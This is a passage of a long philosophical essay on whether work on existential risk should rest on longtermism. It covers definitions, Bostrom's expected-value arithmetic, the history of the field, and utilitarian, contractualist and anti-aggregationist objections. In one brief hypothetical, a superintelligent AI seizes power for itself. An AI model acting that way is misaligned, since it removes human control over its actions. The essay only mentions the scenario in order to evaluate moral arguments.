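# Longtermism as a justification for existential risk work: moral pluralism, dependence on utilitarianism and the case for decoupling

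## What existential risk and longtermism mean, and how they came to be joined

Existential risk is the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Philosophers, natural scientists and policy researchers have studied such events as one subject since the early 2000s, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Neither idea implies the other. Someone can worry about nuclear war without having a view about the far future, and a longtermist might decide that building good institutions matters more than preventing any single disaster. But some of the philosophers who made existential risk a field of study also developed the longtermist case for reducing it, and much of the field's money later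 came from people who accepted that case.

### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Extinction risk is the probability that the human species dies out. Global catastrophic risk is the probability of an event that does serious harm worldwide, though authors disagree about how serious. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, collects several definitions. Some require only significant harm to a large part of humanity, while another requires the death of roughly 10% of the world's population, or comparable damage. Existential risk is the probability of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a permanent collapse or dystopia.

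Suppose a nuclear war kills four billion people, about half of everyone alive. The survivors keep farming, preserve some of the libraries, and over three centuries rebuild roughly what they had. This would be the worst event in history and a global catastrophe on any definition, but it would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovers. Now suppose that a world government acquires surveillance tools good enough to defeat every future rebellion, and holds all later generations in servitude. Everyone lives out a normal lifespan, and the species is in no danger of dying out. This is still an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost the better futures that were open to it.

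| Event | Does *Homo sapiens* die out? | Does it kill 10% of people? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills half of humanity, which recovers | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent world dictatorship, no early deaths | No | No | Yes |
| Asteroid impact kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans slowly evolve into a flourishing successor species | Yes | No | No |

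The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity, where an "endurable" disaster allows recovery and a "terminal" one does not. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be global but endurable, though Bostrom adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

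In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reworded his definition. An existential risk became one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to a "premature" end, or drastically and permanently reduce its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the eventual heat death of the universe guarantees that humanity will end at some point, so extinction as such cannot be what people should try to prevent.

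In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential risk more briefly, as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides the outcomes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form). Ord uses "humanity" broadly. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that the word does not exclude the value of other animals, the environment or any species that might succeed ours.

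All of these definitions depend on some idea of a good future, because nobody can say that potential has been wasted without one. Bostrom openly acknowledged this in his 2002 paper, and his own idea was specific. He counted as an existential disaster any future in which human life continued but never developed into "posthumanity", meaning descendants radically enhanced by technology. Critics have objected to building so much into a definition, but the basic concept doesn't require such a specific idea. Greaves notes that even people who doubt that early extinction would be very bad will probably want a word for outcomes like the permanent dictatorship.

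### Longtermism and the moral views beneath it

Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, credits the philosopher William MacAskill with coining the term in 2017, while Beard and Torres credit Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Steele's date seems more reliable, because MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, says that this family of views had no name until recently. Beckstead had, however, argued for the idea itself.

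MacAskill settled on the definition given at the start, which makes improving the long-term future *a* key moral priority. Strong longtermism replaces "a" with "the". *Summary*, Thornley's digest of Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism, separates an axiological version, about how good our actions are, from a deontic version, about what we ought to do. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, limit the claim to "many situations". These versions share roughly the claim that effects on the long-term future are the most important consideration in at least the weightiest decisions we face today. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, drop the adjective and use "longtermism" for the strong thesis, so the word alone can refer to either view in the literature.

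On these views, how bad extinction is depends on how we count people who do not yet exist. According to total utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. Twenty billion happy people are then twice as good as ten billion equally happy ones, and the total is smaller for each happy person who never comes into existence. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse *for someone*. A child who is never conceived does not exist, so no one is worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Beard and Torres quote, described utilitarians as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", but total utilitarians are not neutral about making happy people.

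*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) compares how bad extinction would be by person-affecting and total utilitarian standards. Bostrom estimated that a sudden end would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives then in progress, an enormous loss of 240 billion years of life. He put this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so a person-affecting utilitarian would treat preventing extinction as one very important cause among several. But he added that if some people already alive might survive to enjoy a vastly better future, they too have an astronomical amount to lose. For a total utilitarian, the loss of 240 billion years is tiny compared with the loss of all the lives that would never begin.

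### The argument from future numbers

The reasoning that makes those unlived lives decisive has four premises.

1. The future could hold a very large number of people.
2. Their lives would, on the whole, be good.
3. Other things equal, it is better that more good lives are lived, whenever they are lived.
4. People today can lower the risk that those lives never happen.

The conclusion is that lowering this risk has enormous expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a project has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 10 lives. Besides its four premises, the argument therefore needs the rule that we should prefer the act with the highest expected value when outcomes are uncertain. Without that rule, a tiny chance of a huge benefit need not count for much.

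Even a fairly modest estimate of how many people might yet live gives tiny reductions in extinction risk a large expected value. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth, some 500 trillion people might yet live. An action that lowered the probability of losing them all by one in a million would have an expected value of 500 million lives (500 trillion divided by a million), even if it was very unlikely to succeed.

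Bostrom's 2003 figures were larger because they included space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, holds about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and if each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, 10<sup>23</sup> could live at once. Computer-simulated minds would raise the number further. Bostrom assumed that the resources around one star could power 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and that simulating a human brain would take about 10<sup>17</sup>, which would allow 10<sup>25</sup> minds per star and 10<sup>38</sup> in the supercluster. These are guesses about technology that nobody has built, and Bostrom said the exact values did not matter so long as they were huge.

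Bostrom argued that utilitarians should give far more weight to reducing existential risk than to settling space sooner, even though on the biological estimate every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything we do now could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most, whereas a catastrophe would forfeit the whole future. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of risk loses as much expected value as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could shorten their instruction to maximise expected well-being to "Minimize existential risk!"

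In a 2013 paper, Bostrom took the arithmetic further. He used an estimate that the future could contain 10<sup>54</sup> years of subjective life, and gave it only a 1% chance of being right. He wrote that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or 10<sup>20</sup> lives. The multiplication actually yields about 10<sup>30</sup> lives of a century each, so Bostrom understated the result by a factor of ten billion, though the error makes no difference to the argument. Beard and Torres point out that some readers take such results as a reason to reject the premises.

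Premise 2 has drawn less attention than the numbers. Bostrom called it a weak assumption because people commonly suppose that most present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the galaxy could presumably provide lives at least that good. A minority of researchers are less sure, and worry about futures with suffering on an astronomical scale.

Short versions of the argument tend to omit premise 3. Plant, in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, reports the three premises of MacAskill's book: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill doubts that these are particularly controversial, and many people would accept them. But someone with a person-affecting view can accept all three, taking the first to mean that whoever does come to exist will matter as much as we do. On that reading, the premises readily support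 sparing later generations a dystopia. To give a reason to regret extinction, which would leave no later generations to spare, the argument also needs the omitted premise or an equivalent.

### How the two ideas were joined

People feared human extinction long before longtermism, and for decades that fear did not rest on calculations about how many people might one day live across the galaxies. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Ten years later Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a joint manifesto that war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, and they dwelt on the slow deaths of the people who would be caught in it. The utilitarian concern about extinction developed separately and less publicly. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, had already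 called extinction the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian standpoint.

Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all the threats together and measured them by the potential they would destroy. *Astronomical Waste* added the moral calculations a year later, and in 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Beard and Torres call this work the first of three "waves" of research. It was based on total utilitarianism and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Researchers in this wave listed possible causes of disaster and traced how each might lead to existential catastrophe.

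The second wave came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Ord was working on global health and poverty in 2009 when he set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) reports that he was by then at the Future of Humanity Institute, urging academics to think far harder about extinction. Much of the movement made a similar shift. Effective altruists compared causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one was, a test that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had developed. If most of the people one could help live in the future, safeguarding the future scores very high on importance, and hardly anyone was working on it. Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage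 wrote that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, rather than the billions of painful deaths.

Effective altruists then gave financial support to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. They also helped to found new centres, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In 2018 Hilary Greaves established the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford to work on the philosophy and economics of the long-term future. Beard and Torres judge that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions, though they cite no count. Two books presented the combined case to general readers, and by the time the second appeared, a newcomer could easily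 have taken existential risk and longtermism for a single subject. *The Precipice* (2020) was mainly about the risks, and offered several moral grounds for reducing them besides the size of the future. *What We Owe the Future*, which MacAskill published in August 2022 to wide press coverage and an endorsement from Elon Musk, was about longtermism itself, with extinction as one of its main applications.

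Beard and Torres's third wave is evidence that existential risk research can be done without longtermist premises. It drew in researchers from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy, who were less interested in ethics and often did not share the aim of maximising future value. In 2014 Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh borrowed from research on planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay stable, and asked how much disturbance human societies could absorb before suffering irreversible harm. Three scholars of disaster law at Copenhagen, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, argued that a modest shock could ruin a civilisation that was already fragile, so a list of spectacular hazards would miss part of the danger. Beard and Torres have both worked in the field they describe, and their third wave includes Torres's own proposals. They also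 say that the waves overlap and that individual scholars have moved between them. Even so, people were doing serious work on existential risk without longtermist premises before 2002, and others were doing so again by 2014.

### Three ways to decouple them

Decoupling means separating work on existential risk from longtermism. People who propose it may mean any of three separations, and one can accept some without accepting the others.

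Decoupling in research means removing longtermism from the field's definitions and methods. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at the Cambridge centre classified catastrophes by the critical system that fails (such as food supply or a tolerable climate), the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. Researchers can classify a volcanic winter this way without relying on any view about whether it would be good for trillions of people to live later, even if they are convinced longtermists themselves.

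Decoupling in justification changes the reason for acting. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, distinguishes Going Extinct from Being Extinct. She argues that the badness lies in Going Extinct, because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings" as the catastrophe unfolds, and not in the loss of the value that future people would have brought. On this view, a disaster that kills most people is nearly as bad as one that kills everybody, so Kuhlemann wants the field to spend more time on slow, messy problems such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity.

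Decoupling in communication changes only the reasons advocates give other people. *Book review*, an essay on *The Precipice*, sets the crushing weight of the future beside the plainer motive that we don't want to die. A campaigner for pandemic defences might be moved entirely by the first motive but tell a legislator only that an engineered virus could kill her, her children and most of her constituents.

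## How far the longtermist argument depends on utilitarianism

A total utilitarian can accept every step of the argument from future numbers without adding anything to her moral view. She gives a life the same weight whenever it takes place, adds up benefits across people, counts the creation of a happy person as a gain, ranks risky options by expected value, and thinks we ought to choose whatever ranks highest. Plenty of people hold some of these five commitments without the others. A Kantian, for example, might regard birth dates as morally irrelevant and still deny that anyone has a duty to maximise the good. To tell whether longtermism depends on utilitarianism, we have to ask which of the five it needs, and the answer varies between versions of longtermism.

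Two of the argument's four premises, about the size of the future and our power to protect it, are factual. The premise that future people's lives would be good requires some standard of a good life, but that standard need not be utilitarian. The remaining premise, that it is better for more people to live good lives, whenever they live, is the main moral assumption. It implies that creating happy people has value and that this value does not depend on when they live. Moving from one such life to trillions also requires adding up the value of each life, and giving small chances much weight requires the rule of maximising expected value. These assumptions concern only what would be good, so the argument needs a further premise about duty to establish what anyone must do.

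### One programme, valued in several ways

Suppose a programme would lower the probability of human extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it saves 8 million lives in expectation. If 10<sup>16</sup> future people count equally with them, it also saves 10 trillion future lives in expectation, 1.25 million times as many. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, attribute the 10<sup>16</sup> figure to the researcher Jason Matheney, who gave it as a low estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth.

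The ratio falls quickly if future lives count for less merely because they come later, which economists call "pure time preference". If 10 billion people are born each century, or about 100 million a year, 10<sup>16</sup> lives take 100 million years. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, a life that begins a century from now counts for 37% of a present one, and a life that begins in 500 years counts for less than 1%. All 10<sup>16</sup> lives together then count for only as much as 10 billion present lives (100 million a year divided by 0.01). A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them is worth 10 million present lives, only slightly more than the 8 million.

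| How future people count | Value of the programme to them, in present lives | Multiple of the 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> people, equally | 10 trillion | 1,250,000 |
| Only 10<sup>14</sup> people, equally | 100 billion | 12,500 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> people, each at a thousandth of a living person's weight | 10 billion | 1,250 |
| Equally, but value stops rising at a trillion lives | 1 billion | about 125 |
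| 10<sup>16</sup> people, discounted at 0.1% a year | 100 million | 12.5 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> people, discounted at 1% a year | 10 million | 1.25 |
| Creating people has no value | 0 | 0 |

Strong longtermism also requires comparing the programme with the best thing we could do for people now. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use insecticide-treated bednets for this comparison, which save a life in malarial regions for around $4,000. They also estimate, cautiously in their view, that $1 billion of careful spending on the safety of artificial intelligence would cut existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. If returns held steady at larger scales, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the programme's 0.1 points would cost $100 billion. Bednets for the same money would save 25 million people. On these figures, the nets save more lives than the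 programme if only living people count, and future people have to add at least 17 million lives to reverse the result. They add vastly more than that if they count equally, but a pure time preference of about 0.6% a year reduces their contribution to below 17 million.

### Impartiality over time

Greaves and MacAskill accept this dependence. They call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" and say their argument would fail at even a modest positive rate. They think the assumption is safe because moral philosophers almost universally endorse it. Economists are more divided. In a survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of academic experts on discounting agreed with a zero rate.

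One doesn't have to be a utilitarian to reject discounting people's welfare because they will live later. If a company buries toxic waste that will poison a child in 300 years, most people would think the child's date of birth doesn't excuse the harm, whatever they believe about maximising welfare. Non-utilitarians more often defend partiality, meaning special concern for one's family, one's compatriots and perhaps one's contemporaries. Partiality weakens the argument much less than discounting does, because a fixed weight doesn't compound over the centuries. Someone who cared a thousand times as much about living people as about future ones would still value the programme's effect on the future at 10 billion lives, compared with 25 million for the bednets. She would have to favour the living by a factor of nearly 600,000 to prefer the bednets. Greaves and MacAskill likewise doubt that any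 plausible model of partiality discounts future people steeply enough to undermine the argument.

### The value of creating happy people

A person-affecting view excludes the 10 trillion and counts only the losses of people alive at the time. Greaves and MacAskill concede that, in the spirit of such a view, extinction is "in itself at worst neutral", and that the far-future benefits of preventing it may exceed the benefits of bednets only if we accept a controversial theory of population.

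"The Case for Strong Longtermism" also uses an example that doesn't require us to think it good to create people. An artificial superintelligence, a system far better than humans at virtually every intellectual task, might seize power for itself. Or an authoritarian government might build one first and use it to rule the world, with an AI police force to stop rebellions and an AI successor to pursue the leader's goals after his death. A large population could live under either regime for as long as civilisation lasts. Work that steers us towards a better future improves the lives of people who will exist in any case.

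This is a strong defence of longtermism, but it gives little reason to prevent extinction. Someone with a person-affecting view might have a longtermist reason to prevent lasting tyranny but no reason to prevent extinction beyond what she owes to the people who would die.

The reply also fails on some person-affecting views. Choices that shape the next few centuries also change who meets whom and which children they have, so mostly different people would live under the better regime than under the worse one. On a "narrow" view, no particular person is then better off, and the two outcomes cannot be compared. Greaves and MacAskill consider narrow views implausible for that reason and rely on "wide" views, which pair people in one outcome with people in the other and compare well-being within each pair.

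Greaves and MacAskill also need the AI example when they use their most cautious estimate of the future population. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. By their estimates, $100 of further asteroid detection would then save 0.00003 lives and $100 of pandemic preparedness would save 0.02, both less than the 0.025 lives that $100 of bednets would save. The same amount spent on AI safety would save the equivalent of 100 lives. But they say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide the AI safety estimates, so they rely on expert surveys and their own judgement. Very little of their case remains for a reader who shares their caution about the size of the future but distrusts the AI figure.

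Some theories of value count creating happy people as an improvement but deny that the improvement keeps growing in proportion to their number. Average utilitarians, for instance, rank outcomes by average welfare. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) imagine 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian will create the new people if there are enough of them, but an average utilitarian never will, because no number of people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2. On such a view, the number of people who could live in the future need not be decisive.

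However, Tarsney and Thomas point out that real choices always have a background population whose well-being they do not affect. It includes everyone who has already lived, countless animals and possibly aliens. Suppose this background contains *Z* individuals with an average welfare of *z*, and we add *n* people with a welfare of *w*. The average rises by *n*(*w* − *z*)/(*Z* + *n*). If *Z* is much larger than *n*, this is very nearly *n*(*w* − *z*)/*Z*, so doubling the number of people added roughly doubles the gain.

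If the earlier choice also includes a background population of 10<sup>15</sup> individuals with a welfare of 1, raising the 10 billion people to 2 lifts the overall average by about 0.00001. Creating a trillion people at 1.5 lifts it by about 0.0005, fifty times as much, so the average utilitarian now makes the same choice as the total utilitarian. More exactly, she behaves like a "critical-level" utilitarian, who counts a new life as a gain if its welfare exceeds some fixed level, in this case the average welfare of the background. Tarsney and Thomas prove comparable results for several egalitarian theories.

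How much this helps longtermists depends on the background population. It has to be large compared with the population at stake. Tarsney and Thomas defend the claim that it is at least substantially larger than the present and near-future human population, but it could still be far smaller than 10<sup>16</sup>. Including insects, which number in the quintillions at any one time, would make it much larger, but that requires deciding whether an insect counts as a full member of the population. The background population must also be less happy than future people would be, or creating them lowers the average. Every theory they consider ranks outcomes purely by how many individuals exist at each level of welfare. Their result therefore makes the argument less dependent on *total* utilitarianism, but it gives people who reject this way of ranking outcomes no reason to accept the argument.

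### Expected value and very small chances

Greaves and MacAskill say that their case may depend on one controversial assumption, about very small probabilities. These probabilities enter the argument in two places. The first is the chance of an astronomically large future. Their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future people depends on possibilities such as space settlement. Even a 0.01% credence that humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total. But the programme's advantage over bednets doesn't depend on such possibilities. If we count only the 10<sup>14</sup> people who might live on Earth, the programme still saves 100 billion of them in expectation, 4,000 times as many people as the bednets would.

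The other is the chance that a particular contribution makes any difference. Suppose Maria ignores all probabilities below one in a million. She can endorse the programme as a whole, because it changes the probability of extinction by one in a thousand. But if the programme costs $100 billion, her gift of $10,000 changes that probability by only one in ten billion. The gift saves a million future lives in expectation, but her rule gives it no weight, so she should instead buy bednets, which would save two or three people. If ten million donors reason as Maria does, the programme will get no money from them, even though each of them thinks it well worth $100 billion.

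Other departures from expected value threaten the longtermist argument less. Greaves and MacAskill argue that risk aversion strengthens their case, since a cautious person has extra reason to insure against catastrophe. That seems right if she most wants to avoid extinction. An equally cautious person who fears a future full of suffering more than an empty one could draw the opposite conclusion.

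Value might also have an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, describes a future in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live at any one time, at peace and on a restored Earth. According to the article, it would go against common sense to trade this for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good that future was. Total utilitarians have to accept the trade if the better future is good enough. If instead value stops rising at the equivalent of a trillion good lives, the programme's effect on the future is worth only 1 billion lives. That is still forty times what the bednets achieve, but the bednets would do more good if the limit were much lower.

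All these calculations use probabilities that nobody can measure, and a critic might fairly say that longtermists have picked theirs to suit their conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill respond by asking how pessimistic we would have to be for bed nets to save more lives. Suppose we expect only 10<sup>14</sup> future people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion would remove just 0.001% of that chance. Then $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bed nets. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but admit that the matter is contentious.

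### Adding up tiny chances

Many non-utilitarians accept that numbers matter but object to the way utilitarians add up harms and benefits. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but doing so would make the passengers somewhat late. It seems wrong to let him die no matter how many passengers there are. Yet if their complaints about the delay simply added up, enough of them would outweigh his life. Some philosophers conclude that when we decide what we owe people, we must compare complaints one person at a time. Others allow us to add complaints together, but only when each is serious enough relative to the strongest complaint on the other side.

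Curran applies this to a choice much like the longtermist's. A philanthropist can treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people, who all face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in the same catastrophe, and halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves 50 people and the treatment saves 10. But the treatment raises each patient's chance of survival from zero to almost one, while the research raises each citizen's by one in two million.

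Curran uses a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve to decide whether such small complaints are serious enough to add up. The test is based on what one person would have to risk for another. If a man sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, with no traffic in sight, he would be wrong to stay where he is for fear that a car might appear and kill him. So a tiny risk of death is no more relevant to a nearly certain death than a headache is.

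On Curran's view, the citizens' complaints are just as weak if we consider the deaths themselves instead of each person's chance of dying. If the 100 million citizens ran separate risks, about 100 of them would die without the research and 50 with it, and the philanthropist could cite the 50 people saved to justify the research to the patients. But a catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one, so he can be almost certain that his research will save nobody. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million possible deaths by how unlikely the research is to prevent it.

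Someone might object that we should decide whether complaints are relevant before we discount them. One person's death is surely relevant when weighed against another's, so the complaints of the 100 million would prevail. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that saves many travellers a lot of time but exposes the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. If we weighed the islander's undiscounted death against the travellers' convenience, we could never open the route, or impose any other tiny risk of death for benefits less important than saving a life.

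*Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), includes both supporters and critics of the view. In one chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers longtermism from the standpoint of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and their objections may not be added together. Curran assumes, for the sake of argument, that future people have complaints just as we do and that their number is fixed. Their complaints are still weak, because we have so little reliable control over the distant future. The contractualist case for preventing extinction is weaker still, since people who never exist cannot complain.

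However, the same reasoning seems to rule out things that governments plainly ought to do. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. Engineering works would remove the danger but use up the money needed for one dying patient. The works would save 5,000 people in expectation, yet contractualism appears to favour the patient. Curran replies that a government should judge whole programmes of disaster protection. Over many places and years, such a programme is almost sure to save somebody, who would have a strong complaint if the government dropped it. She doubts that anyone could combine enough long-term projects to be as sure of saving somebody.

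Curran admits the reply has gaps. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still falls short for a strict contractualist, and a useless project could gain approval by joining a successful programme. She also grants that readers may treat the conflict as evidence against anti-aggregative theories rather than longtermism. She suggests that perhaps no consistent theory has us save the man on the track and also lets us attend to catastrophic risks.

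Her argument also applies beyond longtermism. If complaints never add up, we can't appeal to the 8 million any more than to the 10 trillion to justify the programme that cuts extinction risk by one in a thousand, because each living person gains only a slightly better chance of survival while a dying patient gains a life. If serious complaints may add up, the size of the risk matters. The man at the roadside has no excuse when the risk to him is one in two million, but it is much less clear that he must accept a risk of one in a thousand. Complaints of that size might well be relevant, and 8 billion people have them. So the objection is much more damaging to the case for a donor buying a tiny reduction in risk than to the case for action by governments that could reduce the risk noticeably.

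### From what is best to what we must do

Curran is willing to grant that long-term projects do the most good. But she denies that this obliges us to choose them, and she thinks choosing them may even be wrong when they conflict with urgent individual claims.

Greaves and MacAskill use a principle of stakes-sensitivity to move from a claim about value to one about duty. The principle holds that when a great deal of value is at stake, we ought to choose a near-best option if doing so violates no serious moral constraint and requires comparatively little personal sacrifice. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* examines whether the principle justifies this move, along with the "non-identity problem", the puzzle of how we can wrong future people if they would not have existed had we acted differently. Greaves and colleagues argue more simply that morality requires longtermist efforts of us because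 the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the principle is extremely modest because moderate deontologists already allow high stakes to override even serious constraints. Most people would break a promise to save a city. But the principle measures the stakes by the total value involved, and anti-aggregationists reject that measure. Adding passengers to the train increases the total harm from delay without limit, but on their view it never creates a duty to let the man die. They can accept that high stakes override constraints while holding that stakes are high only when some individual has a great deal to lose. The essay falls back on the claim that good people want to act well and don't confine themselves to their duties. That may be enough to recommend longtermist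 work to a willing philanthropist, but it doesn't give anyone grounds to say that others are wrong to choose differently.

*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) argues that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals. A government has no private life for moral demands to intrude on, and it can spend enough to change a probability by more than one part in ten billion.

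### Which versions need which assumptions

| Version of longtermism | Near-equal weight for later lives | Adding up across people | Value in creating happy people | Expected value even for tiny chances | Duty to promote the good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: the future is one key priority | Some weight is enough | No | No | No | No, if we have other duties to later people |
| Strong, about value, through preventing extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | For small contributions | No |
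| Strong, about value, through improving a future that exists anyway | Yes | Yes | No | For small contributions | No |
| Strong, about duty | Yes | Yes, even against urgent individual claims | Only if the aim is to prevent extinction | For small contributions | Yes |

Weak longtermism requires very little. Someone who thinks that justice requires us to leave later generations a decent world can accept it without having views about trillions of lives. Even the contractualist Curran describes can support long-term projects that we are confident will work, such as her example of leaving money in trust.

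Strong longtermism is more demanding, and writers disagree about how far it depends on utilitarianism. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues against treating survival as the only long-term priority, assumes that a wide variety of moral views entail strong longtermism and that "risk-neutrality, totalism, and utilitarianism are not required". But Cremer and Kemp write that "the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism is, for now, weak". They observe that other traditions give reasons to care about extinction, such as obligations between generations, but that these reasons don't make the far future more important than everything else.

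Much of this disagreement comes from confusing claims about value with claims about duty. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, treats longtermism purely as a claim about which options are better, and that claim may well be true only because of the decisions we happen to face. In this sense, the Forethought position is largely right. Egalitarians, people who give priority to the worse off, and deontologists who think the best act is sometimes forbidden can all agree that most of what is at stake lies in the far future. But they must still add up benefits across people and refuse to discount later benefits.

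Cremer and Kemp's description fits strong longtermism better as a claim about duty. Many people who reject utilitarianism do so because of cases like the train, in which a large number of small interests outweighs one person's life. To accept the strong claim about duty, they would have to concede much the same point, and the available arguments give them little reason to do so.

Even if readers grant every assumption, the standard case supports a weaker conclusion than the label "strong longtermism" suggests. Greaves and Tarsney argue that it supports only a minimal longtermism, on which work to reduce a few risks is very valuable at current levels of spending. It doesn't show that far-future effects should determine nearly all our choices, or that they would still do so after the world had invested heavily in reducing those risks. Greaves and MacAskill themselves are unsure whether strong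 longtermism would remain true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects.

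## Objections to resting the field on one contested morality

Critics of the link between existential risk and longtermism often make three objections at once. The legitimacy objection is that a few people's values should not steer decisions that affect everyone. The error objection is that nobody knows which moral theory is true, so relying on just one is risky. The strategic objection is that longtermism puts off people who would otherwise support work against catastrophes.

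The objection that total utilitarianism may be false is separate from the objections that arise because most people do not accept it. If philosophers proved the theory tomorrow, the first objection would disappear. But most citizens would still not accept the theory, so a government that acted on it would be imposing it on them, and campaigners who preached it might still lose their audience. If an advertising campaign instead converted nine in ten people, few would complain that the theory was alien to them, but it would be no more likely to be true.

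A convinced longtermist can easily accept the strategic objection, because she wants to prevent catastrophes and has no reason to use an argument that makes this harder. She might add that the theory also attracts people. Longtermist donors and researchers built much of the field, and some of them might not have joined it for more ordinary reasons. Whether the theory repels more support than it attracts is an empirical question. The other two objections raise harder philosophical problems.

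### Disagreement, doubt and relativism

The legitimacy objection starts from moral pluralism, the fact that reasonable people hold different moral views, and from the demand that their shared projects not rest on any one of those views. A Catholic and a utilitarian on the same town council may each be certain of their own view and still agree that the town's flood plan should not presuppose either. The error objection starts from moral uncertainty, a person's or group's doubt about which moral theory is true. A philanthropist could have such doubts even if everyone she knew held the same moral view.

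Neither objection requires relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person's outlook. Relativism would weaken the error objection, because if total utilitarianism were true for the people who hold it, they would not be making a mistake by relying on it.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, which report the views of 1,785 academic philosophers in 2020, show that philosophers can disagree about which moral theory is right without being relativists. The respondents divided fairly evenly among three families of moral theory. Yet 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and only 26% leaned the other way.

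### The argument from representation

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the most detailed case against the field's moral foundations in *Democratising Risk*, released in 2021 and published as a book chapter in 2024. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. When they released the paper, they said they agreed with some parts of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism. They objected to the combination of the three, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". Their argument from representation has roughly five premises.

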